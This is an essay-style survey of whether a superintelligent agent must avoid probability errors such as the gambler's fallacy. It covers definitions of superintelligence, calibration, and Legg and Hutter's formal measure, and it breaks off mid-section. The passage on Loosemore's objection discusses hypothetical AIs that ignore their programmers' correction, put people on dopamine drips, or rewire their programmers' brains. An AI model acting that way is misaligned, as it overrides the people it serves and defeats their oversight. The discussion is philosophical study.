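# Whether a superintelligent agent must avoid basic probability errors

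## What counts as a basic probability error, and what counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent whose intellect far exceeds that of human beings. It is unclear whether an agent could qualify if it designed better jet engines than any living engineer but believed that a fair coin is due for tails after five heads in a row. That belief is an elementary error about chance, which a few lines of arithmetic expose, but people often make such errors even when they know the arithmetic. Whether an agent that makes them counts as superintelligent depends on how the term is defined, and definitions differ. It also depends on the error, because several different faults are called bad probabilistic reasoning.

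### Probability as degree of belief

For judging an agent's reasoning, it is more useful to treat probability as how strongly the agent believes something than as how often something happens in a long series of trials. Philosophers call this strength of belief a credence, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines when credences are coherent. Given a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, no credence may be negative, the credences in the possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the total credence in the possibilities where the claim holds.

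Two rules follow immediately. The complement rule is P(not A) = 1 − P(A), because exactly one of A and not-A must be true. An agent with a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A breaks this rule, and would accept a pair of bets that together lose money whether or not A is true. The conjunction rule is that P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). A can be true either with B or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term cannot be negative.

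Bayes' rule covers evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence, and P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, whether or not H is true. An agent that learns E by this rule sets to zero its credence in every possibility that E rules out, then multiplies its remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Philosophers disagree more about this requirement for changing beliefs than about the requirement that beliefs be coherent at a single moment.

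### Three standard errors

The conjunction fallacy is rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Someone commits it by giving a minister a 20% chance of resigning this year but a 30% chance of resigning this year over a scandal. This is wrong because each added detail can only remove possibilities. Many people made a similar error in the psychologists' Linda experiment, probably because the added detail made a better story.

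Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common something is when judging a particular instance of it. Imagine a disease that affects 1 person in 100, with a test that catches 90% of those who have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 test positive as well. A positive result therefore places a person in a group of 585, of whom 90 are ill, which is about 15%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

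0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15.

People who neglect the base rate answer close to 90%, which is the proportion of ill people who test positive, rather than the proportion of people testing positive who are ill. If 30 in 100 patients at a clinic had the disease, the same test result would mean an 89% chance of illness.

Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, describe the gambler's fallacy as the mistaken belief that a lengthening run of heads from an unbiased coin makes tails ever more likely. If the flips are independent, the chance of tails after five heads is still one half. The share of heads approaches one half in the long run because later flips dilute the early run, without compensating for it with extra tails. If five heads are followed by a thousand flips, half of them heads, the total is 505 heads in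 1,005 flips, or 50.2%.

These errors differ in how much they depend on the agent's other beliefs. The conjunction fallacy is incoherent whatever else the agent believes. Base-rate neglect is a conflict between the agent's answer and figures the agent accepts, so an observer cannot identify it without knowing what prevalence the agent has in mind. The gambler's fallacy is incoherent only if the agent also believes the flips are independent. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that the flips are independent and that the coin changes sides 60% of the time. After one head, its credence in tails is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, which is coherent.

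*Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (Dorst 2024) argues that we should expect the gambler's fallacy from reasoners who start out unsure how a random process works. As they watch an independent process, they rule out "streaky" hypotheses faster than "switchy" ones, so for a time most of them expect too many switches. Dorst's definition of the fallacy is a little wider than that of Farmer and colleagues. The difference matters in the two-hypothesis example, where the agent's credence in tails falls to about 0.53 after five heads because the run is itself evidence against switching. For tails to seem *ever more* likely as the run grows, the agent needs a stranger hypothesis, in which the coin's tendency to switch builds up. That hypothesis would be wrong about coins, but an agent could hold it coherently.

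### Four faults that look alike

Incoherence is a conflict among an agent's own credences, whereas calibration and accuracy compare those credences with the world. An agent is calibrated if events to which it gives probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time, and accurate if its credences are close to the actual outcomes. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day every day is coherent but badly calibrated. One who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is coherent and calibrated, but these forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A third, who announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, is also calibrated and far more accurate. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.57 for the 90% forecaster, 0.21 for the 30% forecaster and 0 for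 the perfect one.

A predictor can be calibrated without being coherent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example in which a predictor estimates the probability of an event A and, separately, the probability of not-A. It gives A a probability of 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, and is always right. It gives not-A a probability of 0.5 every time. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, since not-A does occur in half the cases. Coherence requires the two probabilities to sum to 1, but in every case they sum to 0.5 or 1.5.

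Calibration and coherence are still linked. Kato proves that if an agent's answers to every question are calibrated, they must be coherent *on average*. An agent whose average credence in "A and B" over many cases is higher than its average credence in A cannot be calibrated on both. Kato cites an audit of a commercial prediction model whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels, requested one at a time, summed to 1.14 on average. This points to miscalibration on at least one of the three questions, even without checking the correct labels, whereas a single incoherent set of answers would not.

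A bad prior held coherently is a third kind of fault. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Coherence and Bayes' rule do not guarantee that the researcher will become more confident that the next raven will be black, although it seems obvious that this should happen. Some coherent priors lead an agent to expect black ravens *less* after seeing so many. A prior of exactly zero is the extreme case, since no evidence that Bayes' rule can process will raise it. Subjective Bayesians hold that every coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities when there is no reason to favour any. So it is disputed whether a foolish but coherent prior is a probability error, even when it leads to very bad predictions.

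The remaining fault is failing to act on sound credences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat this as a separate test. For an internal state of a language model to count as a belief, they want it to be accurate and coherent, and they also want the model to use it in producing its output. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four language models restock a simulated importer for 26 weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion showed up only through noisy symptoms. The models named 84–88% of the problems, typically within a week of onset, but often did not manage stock well. On a cost scale where 0 is a rule that ignores the symptoms and 1 is a Bayesian policy that sees the same symptoms as the models, their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two of the four were below zero. Some of that shortfall may not be a failure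 to act on knowledge, because the Bayesian policy had the simulation's true parameters while the models had only a description in words, and because a model can name a problem without having the right probability for it.

*Bandit* problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, provide a cleaner case. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a model write out a standard rule for such choices, compute each option's value under the rule and then choose, and graded the computation and the choice separately. In bandit experiments that Deb and Krishnan summarise, models gave a correct rationale for 87% of their decisions and still took a familiar option over the one they had just worked out to be best. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples in which a model moving about a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and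 then went that way.

People may show a similar split with coins. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman concluded in 2025 that, for truly random sequences, people commit the gambler's fallacy when they predict the next outcome but not when they state its probability. A reanalysis of their data, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, disputes this.

Odd preferences don't belong on any of these lists. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. He may be irrational in some deep sense, but his predictions can be faultless. The same is true of an agent that takes losing bets because it enjoys betting.

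### What "superintelligent" means

The oldest definitions compare the agent with people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's early essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which is now the usual meaning.

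Good's "all" allows no exceptions, which is a problem even apart from probability, because a careful person already plays noughts and crosses perfectly and so can't be far surpassed at it. Bostrom's "virtually all" does allow some. How far that helps an agent that reasons badly about chance qualify as superintelligent depends on whether reasoning about chance is one domain among many or part of nearly all of them. *The Superintelligent Will* suggests it is part of nearly all of them, since it roughly equates intelligence with skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. But Bostrom also remarks there, in a parenthesis, that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

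Other definitions don't use humans as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected ten definitions by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes this sentence unchanged. One of the ten definitions, by the psychologist David Wechsler, included the ability to "think rationally", which Legg and Hutter leave out. For them, intelligence is the effect of capacities like reasoning and planning, and other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. They do think that a person missing any of the familiar capacities would cope with fewer environments, but that is a claim about the consequences of lacking them, not part of the definition. Their formal version gives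 an agent a score but doesn't mark a human level, so anyone who wants to call an agent superintelligent has to take a threshold from elsewhere.

A third approach is based on an agent's errors instead of its achievements. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a wiki article on advanced AI, calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but a human should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. An agent is instrumentally efficient if the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose. The gambler's fallacy is a directional bias, so an agent that commits it is not epistemically efficient about coin flips. Small incoherences with no predictable direction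 might be compatible with efficiency. A commenter on the article objects that efficiency in this sense is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them, which is a fair worry about using it to define superintelligence.

### Three readings of "must"

Someone who says that a superintelligent agent must avoid basic probability errors may mean that the definition of "superintelligent" rules them out. That can be checked by reading the definition, not by experiment, and the answer can differ between definitions.

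The claim may instead be *causal*, meaning that whatever process makes an agent that capable will tend to remove such errors. A slow resting pulse isn't part of the definition of a champion marathon runner, but the training usually produces one. The relevant evidence for a causal claim is how agents become capable and how their errors affect them. An error that never hurts the agent's performance may well remain.

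Or the claim may be *evidential*, meaning that a basic error is a reason to doubt an agent's capability. Bayes' rule determines how strong a reason it is. Suppose a superintelligent agent would have a 1% chance of making a certain error and a lesser agent a 20% chance. Seeing the error then divides the odds of superintelligence by 20. An observer who began at even odds should now be about 5% confident that the agent is superintelligent. An observer who began at 999 to 1, because they had watched the agent outperform people at everything else for years, should still be about 98% confident.

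That sum assumes the agent made the error, and an observer can be wrong about this too. Researchers sometimes try to read a language model's beliefs with a *probe*, a small separate model trained on its internal activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier work in which they tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on simple factual sentences. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Errors in such a probe could make the model being studied appear to break the complement rule.

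## A machine better than people at nearly everything that believes the gambler's fallacy

Suppose a machine is far better than the best people at science, strategy and persuasion, but commits the gambler's fallacy. When a fair coin has just landed heads three times in a row, it gives tails a 60% chance on the next flip. At other times it gives 50%. It also believes that the coin is fair and the flips are independent, and says so if asked. The 60% conflicts with those beliefs, so the machine is incoherent as well as wrong.

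### What the error costs

The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, gives a forecaster the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who says 50% scores ln 0.5 whichever side comes up. The machine scores ln 0.6 when tails comes up, which is a little better, and ln 0.4 when heads does, which is worse by a larger amount. Each happens half the time, so its average loss compared with the correct forecast is

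½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020.

The loss is measured in *nats*, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. For small errors, it is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so a machine that gave a probability of 51% would lose about 0.0002 nats per forecast. One that gave 90% would lose about 0.51 nats.

A betting example makes 0.020 nats easier to picture. Suppose someone offers the machine an even-money bet on tails after every run of three heads. A common guide to how much to stake is the Kelly rule, under which a gambler stakes whatever fraction of their wealth makes the expected logarithm of wealth as large as possible. If the gambler's probabilities are right, this gives the fastest long-run growth. For a bet at even odds with a probability *p* of winning, the gambler chooses the fraction *f* that maximises

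p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

and the answer is f = 2p − 1. At 50% the rule says not to bet. At 60% it says to stake 20%.

Each win then multiplies the machine's wealth by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. The machine expects to win about 60 bets in 100, which would leave it with 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5 times what it started with, but it actually wins about 50. Each pair of one win and one loss multiplies its wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so after 100 bets it typically has 0.96^50, or about 13%, of its starting wealth. Its average wealth doesn't change, because the bets are fair, but a few very lucky runs keep that average up. About six times in seven, the machine ends with less than it began with.

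The two calculations measure the same thing, because at even odds a Kelly bettor multiplies its wealth by twice the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The logarithm of its wealth therefore falls by the same 0.020 nats per bet that its forecasts lose.

The belief costs the machine nothing if it never bets on coins, but it can cost much more if an opponent knows about the belief and sets the price of the bets. After a run of heads, the machine values a ticket that pays $1 on tails at 60 cents, so the opponent can sell it for 59 cents when it is worth only 50. Because the cost depends on whether the machine bets and with whom, an argument that the belief is too foolish for a superintelligence to hold can't rest on cost alone.

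### "All", "virtually all" and "at least optimal"

Read literally, Good's "all" excludes the coin machine, since any child who answers "one half" does better. But it would also exclude a faultless machine, for the same reason as with noughts and crosses, so it doesn't explain why the error should disqualify a machine. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote more of Good's passage, which suggests a looser reading. Good points out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". That argument requires the machine to be superhuman at designing machines, which it could be while holding a mistaken belief about coins.

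The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky avoids the problem with Good's "all" in *Superintelligent*, an entry on the Arbital wiki. He divides performance in a domain, or class of problems, into five levels: optimal, strongly superhuman, weakly superhuman, about human, and below human. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman *or at least optimal* in every cognitive domain, so perfect play is enough at noughts and crosses. The best possible forecast for a fair coin is 50%, but the coin machine gives a different one after three heads. It is neither optimal nor superhuman at forecasting coin flips, so by this definition it isn't a superintelligence.

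Of the definitions, Arbital's most clearly excludes the coin machine, although the wiki isn't quite consistent. *Advanced agent properties* expects a general superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in *many* domains and efficient relative to humans in every domain. The coin machine isn't efficient about coins, because its error is predictable. A one-line summary on the same page goes further and requires strictly better performance than any human on every cognitive problem, which is impossible in noughts and crosses.

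"Every domain" also needs a limit on what counts as a domain. If any class of problems counts, then "problems this machine gets wrong" is a domain, and only an infallible machine could qualify. Yudkowsky can't intend that, because he says superintelligences are bounded and can't estimate every quantity perfectly. But forecasting coin flips is a natural class of problems, not one defined by the machine's mistakes.

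Bostrom's definition is more lenient. It requires a machine to greatly exceed human cognitive *performance* in *virtually all* domains *of interest*. A machine can meet this standard despite odd beliefs if it performs well enough. The domains must also be of interest, and few people are interested in forecasting single flips of a fair coin. Finally, "virtually all" allows a few weak spots, so if judging chance is one domain among hundreds, alongside chess and protein design, the coin machine is still a superintelligence.

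Someone could object that judging chance isn't a domain of that kind. A general deciding whether to attack has to judge chances, and so does a doctor choosing a treatment or a negotiator wondering whether the other side is bluffing. If nearly every domain involves probability, a fault in it isn't one exception among hundreds. This objection casts doubt on whether such a machine could exist, but it doesn't show that the machine as described falls short of Bostrom's definition. By stipulation, the machine greatly outperforms people in those domains, so the fault either doesn't affect them or does too little harm to matter.

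Counting domains won't settle this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to divide up the possible tasks and weight them. One reasonable scheme might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one a very different score. The coin machine has one defect in a scheme with a single entry for "probability", but dozens in a scheme that lists probability under every science.

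For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a machine is called superintelligent. Arbital's overview gives the example of a program that is building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy. At that point, whether anyone defines the program as intelligent doesn't matter. Yudkowsky also expects many of the problems of controlling AI to appear before full superintelligence. He would hardly think it safe to ignore the coin machine, even though it falls short of superintelligence by his definition.

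### Recent and legal definitions

Newer definitions are mostly easier to satisfy. Google DeepMind's 2025 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". The coin machine easily meets this definition. But it fails what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls the standard view of AGI, which requires a system to be behaviourally indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. The machine is too good at everything else to pass, although its belief about coins is one of the few things that would help, since many normal humans share it.

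The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, also defines superintelligence. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. According to the summary in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill counts an AI as a superintelligence if it can work on its own for long stretches in open-ended settings, can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance in most domains, and might be able to alter itself to escape human control. Matching people is a much lower bar than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". The other conditions concern independence and control, which have little to do with how well a system reasons about chance.

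The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent systems outright. Its sponsors narrowed their description of these systems during that month. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can, or could easily be modified to, "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they unveiled the legislation, the wording that appeared in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* was an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The coin machine fits both descriptions, while a system that merely equalled people at many things would fit only the earlier one.

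Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligent, whatever its breadth of ability, if it has the capabilities to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the government. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes this condition as the ability to plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A machine could meet it while being very bad at most other things, including reasoning about coin flips.

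The ban would also cover systems well below superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's text on "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bans any system with even one. They include the capacity to automate AI research and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the capacity to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, models already in use have some of these traits.

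None of this legal language includes sound reasoning in the definition of superintelligence. A legislature that fears what a machine could do has no reason to exempt it for misjudging coin flips, and such an exemption would let developers avoid the ban by leaving a harmless error in place. But philosophers who ask what superintelligence is may care about the error for its own sake.

President Trump has recently used the word "superintelligence" even more loosely, to mean artificial intelligence in general, which would include a spam filter. According to Common Dreams, he has directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

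### Whether the fault could stay isolated

The coin machine is supposed to be excellent at science, and a lot of science relies on chance events that work like coin flips. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, and engineers test random number generators by checking how often long runs turn up. If the machine applied its belief to this work, it would make mistakes that its colleagues could see. The chance of four heads in four flips is 1/16, so 10,000 sets of four flips should give about 625 with all heads. The machine would expect only 500, because it gives heads a 0.4 chance after three heads in a row, and 1/8 × 0.4 is 1/20. The gap is about five times the ordinary random variation in such a count, so the machine would reject good generators for producing too many heads in a row.

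The belief also conflicts with the coin being fair. Suppose a coin behaved as the machine expects. Out of every 100 tails, 50 would be followed by at least one head, 25 by at least two and 12.5 by at least three. After three heads, each further head has only a 40% chance, so the third and later heads total 12.5/0.6, or about 21. That makes about 96 heads for every 100 tails, so the coin would land heads only 48.9% of the time. A matching error after three tails would bring the figure back to 50%, but long runs would still be too rare. An agent that is good at statistics can work this out quickly if it thinks to compare its coin forecasts with its other beliefs.

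The machine also wouldn't need much experience to find the mistake. Each flip after three heads gives, on average, 0.020 nats of evidence for 50% over 60%, the same as the loss in its score. Evidence of a thousand to one therefore takes ln 1000/0.0204, or about 340 of these flips. One flip in eight follows three heads, so the machine would need to see about 2,700 flips altogether, which a computer can simulate almost instantly.

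The machine can keep this false belief only if something stops these results from correcting it. For example, it might do statistics by explicit calculation but answer casual questions about coins with a quick guess, and never compare the two. Similar splits occur in people, who often feel that tails is due after a run of heads even when they know the arithmetic, and in some language models, which work out the best option under a rule and then choose a different one. A machine that never stakes anything on coins and never scores its coin forecasts could keep the belief indefinitely.

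Richard Loosemore discusses how contradictions spread in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, an essay criticising AI doomsday scenarios. He says beginning AI students learn that a massive contradiction at the base of a logical reasoning system will cause a "creeping irrationality" that eventually ruins its whole store of knowledge. This is a fair description of what happens in classical logic. Suppose a system accepts both A and not-A. From A it can infer "A or B", where B is any claim. From "A or B" and not-A it can infer B. It can therefore prove anything, which makes its proofs worthless.

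Conflicting probabilities do less damage. An agent that uses 60% in one place and 50% in another will give wrong answers to questions that draw on the 60%, and inconsistent answers to questions it can approach in both ways, as with the four heads, but it isn't thereby committed to every claim. How far the errors spread depends on how the agent works. Loosemore's essay distinguishes "canonical logical AI", which reasons from explicit statements, from "swarm relaxation" systems, in which many weak constraints settle into a joint answer. Loosemore thinks that swarm relaxation systems, among which he counts people, tolerate noise and are less brittle than logical ones. People contradict themselves all the time without their knowledge collapsing. So the creeping irrationality is a danger for a logical machine, but much less clearly for one that resembles a brain.

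A machine could believe the gambler's fallacy as an isolated fault, but its failure to correct the fault would need an explanation. That failure is harder to explain the more statistics the machine does and the more it checks its own work.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a surprising mistake is, on its own, weak evidence about a machine's general ability. They build on Schneider's term "hyperintelligence", which covers both superintelligence and *savant systems*. A savant system exceeds humans at one or more things and falls below the normal human standard at others. Schneider's examples include ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Gemini, which far surpassed people in some ways but struggled with tasks as basic as counting. A superintelligence, by contrast, has no *significant* intellectual deficit compared with humans.

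Whether the coin machine is a superintelligence or a savant system depends on what "significant" means. There may be no single answer, because in the betting calculations the same belief costs one holder nothing and typically costs another 87% of its wealth.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer not to place AI on a single scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they think it has far too many dimensions for such a scale. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns, sometimes within a single domain, and making errors that few humans would. They conclude that such errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. But outstanding general intelligence isn't the same as superintelligence,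 and they consider a general superintelligence, better than people at virtually everything, much less likely than a hyperintelligence with gaps.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier that labeled the original correctly gets the altered version badly wrong. Critics have taken this to show that the classifier never understood anything. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues compared such systems to a Potemkin village, a false front with nothing behind it. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the mistakes reveal a different way of seeing, with its own blind spots. They add that humans have blind spots too, and that nobody treats optical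 illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence.

The comparison with illusions is a good one, but it is a weaker defense of the coin machine than it seems. Someone who knows that two lines are equally long may still *see* one as longer, but they don't believe it is, and they will use a ruler if they have to cut a plank. A machine that only felt that tails was due, while forecasting and betting at 50%, would be in the same position. The coin machine, however, forecasts tails at 60% and will bet a fifth of its wealth on it if given the chance.

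Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in part that abilities which go together in humans needn't go together in other minds, so failing at one task is weak evidence about the rest. That seems right about mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, one of their examples. But predicting coin flips is part of doing statistics, so a mistake about coins is some evidence of trouble in statistics, even in a very alien mind. The machine's actual record in statistics would be much better evidence.

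It is strange to find the gambler's fallacy in a machine that can outdo every human statistician, but the error itself is not strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, and the gambler's fallacy is one of the most familiar mistakes people make.

### Loosemore's objection and the replies

Loosemore takes a much harder line on machines with gross faults in their reasoning. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the same essay under its other title, discusses a machine whose programmers tell it to make people happy. It decides to put everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The psychologist Gary Marcus described a machine like this in 2012, and Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2013 text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a superintelligence rewiring people so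 that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore observes that if a person proposed the dopamine drip, most others would take it as a sign of insanity, and asks why the same proposal should be consistent with superintelligence when a machine makes it.

The essay has a better argument than this appeal to how the plan sounds. A machine as intelligent as its makers would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. Yet when the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of a design mistake, it carries on as if it were infallible. Loosemore asks how a machine can be superintelligent and ignore such a huge inconsistency. He adds that a machine that ignores an inconvenient truth once has probably done so many times before, and asks how such a machine could have become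 superintelligent.

The usual reply is that the dopamine machine needn't be mistaken about anything. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes what a machine *knows* from what it *pursues*. The machine may know that its programmers would hate the plan and never meant to ask for it. But it pursues whatever its programming makes it pursue, which may be a certain state of human brains rather than the programmers' intentions. If so, telling it about the design mistake gives it no reason to stop. Yudkowsky makes a related reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had objected that an AI able to control the galaxy would surely be able to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky says that people picture a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its own code and sets it aside if the results look wrong.

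An agent can also act consistently while knowing that it is fallible, since everyone acts on conclusions that might be wrong. It would be inconsistent to admit that a conclusion might be wrong and also give it a probability of 1, but the dopamine machine needn't do that. It could be 99% sure that its programmers made a mistake and still prefer the drips.

Loosemore does have an answer for one kind of machine, one whose goal really is to do what its programmers intended. The programmers' protest is evidence about what that machine is trying to achieve, so ignoring it would be an error of reasoning. Loosemore's proposed "checking code" is an attempt to build a machine of this sort. It would make the machine consult its programmers whenever its plans and their stated intentions seem to differ. Yudkowsky thought such a check an extremely good idea, but worried that a machine whose goal was to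 satisfy the programmers might find it easier to rewire their brains. Loosemore answers that a machine required to ask first would have to ask before rewiring anyone. So they disagree mainly about which goals and checks engineers can reliably give a machine.

The coin machine's fault, unlike the dopamine machine's, is in its beliefs. It says the flips are independent but gives a probability that contradicts this, and no unusual goal explains the contradiction. Enjoying bets on tails could explain why it *bets* that way, but wouldn't make an honest forecast of 60% any less wrong. Bensinger's distinction therefore doesn't protect it from Loosemore's argument, which has some force here even though it is weak against the dopamine machine, for which it was written.

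The force of Loosemore's argument depends on what the machine does when someone points out the conflict. If a colleague shows it that its forecast implies 500 sets of four heads where its own statistics imply 625, and it switches to 50%, then it had never compared the two. Able people have lapses like that, and there would be little reason to suspect its other work. If it accepts every step of the calculation and still says 60%, Loosemore's question about its history becomes hard to answer. A scientist who accepts a proof and then disregards the result would have ruined many experiments, but the machine is supposed to have run them better than anyone else.

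## A coin guesser, a lookup table and a dogmatic Bayesian scored by a formal measure of intelligence

The verbal definitions of superintelligence don't specify what counts as a domain, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can divide and weight the possible tasks without being arbitrary. Legg and Hutter weight them with a formula, which lets us calculate how a mistake about chance affects an agent's score without deciding whether "probability" is one domain or fifty.

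### The formula

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

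A computer must be able to calculate the probabilities in an environment μ, and the total reward over the whole interaction must never exceed 1. Games of chance meet the first condition, because a computer that can't predict how a coin will land can still calculate that the chance of heads is one half.

The agent's expected total reward in μ is V(π, μ), which lies between 0 and 1. An overall score has to combine these values for infinitely many environments, so it can't give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. They define K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program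 about one in a million. The agent's score, its *universal intelligence*, is the weighted sum over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

On the reference machine, no program is the beginning of another, so the sum of the weights, and therefore the score, cannot exceed 1.

The preference for simple environments is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that the best hypothesis is the simplest one that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Examiners mark 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

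The formula doesn't depend on how the agent works. Legg and Hutter let the agent, π, be an algorithm, a function that no computer could calculate, or a person pushing buttons. The agent needn't have beliefs, let alone coherent ones. They also leave efficiency out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

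The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. Its prior gives each computable environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). A prior that leaves out no computable environment is called a *universal prior*. After each observation, AIXI updates by Bayes' rule. It then works out how likely every possible future is and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K(μ) in general.

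In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the endpoint of a scale on which human-level AI and superintelligence are earlier points. They note that other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher average score under AIXI's prior. They define the threshold for superintelligence in words rather than by this score, and set it far above Bostrom's. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

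### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a guessing game. Each round, someone tosses two new 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. With fair coins the chances are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so a player who always guesses "1" earns 50 cents a round on average.

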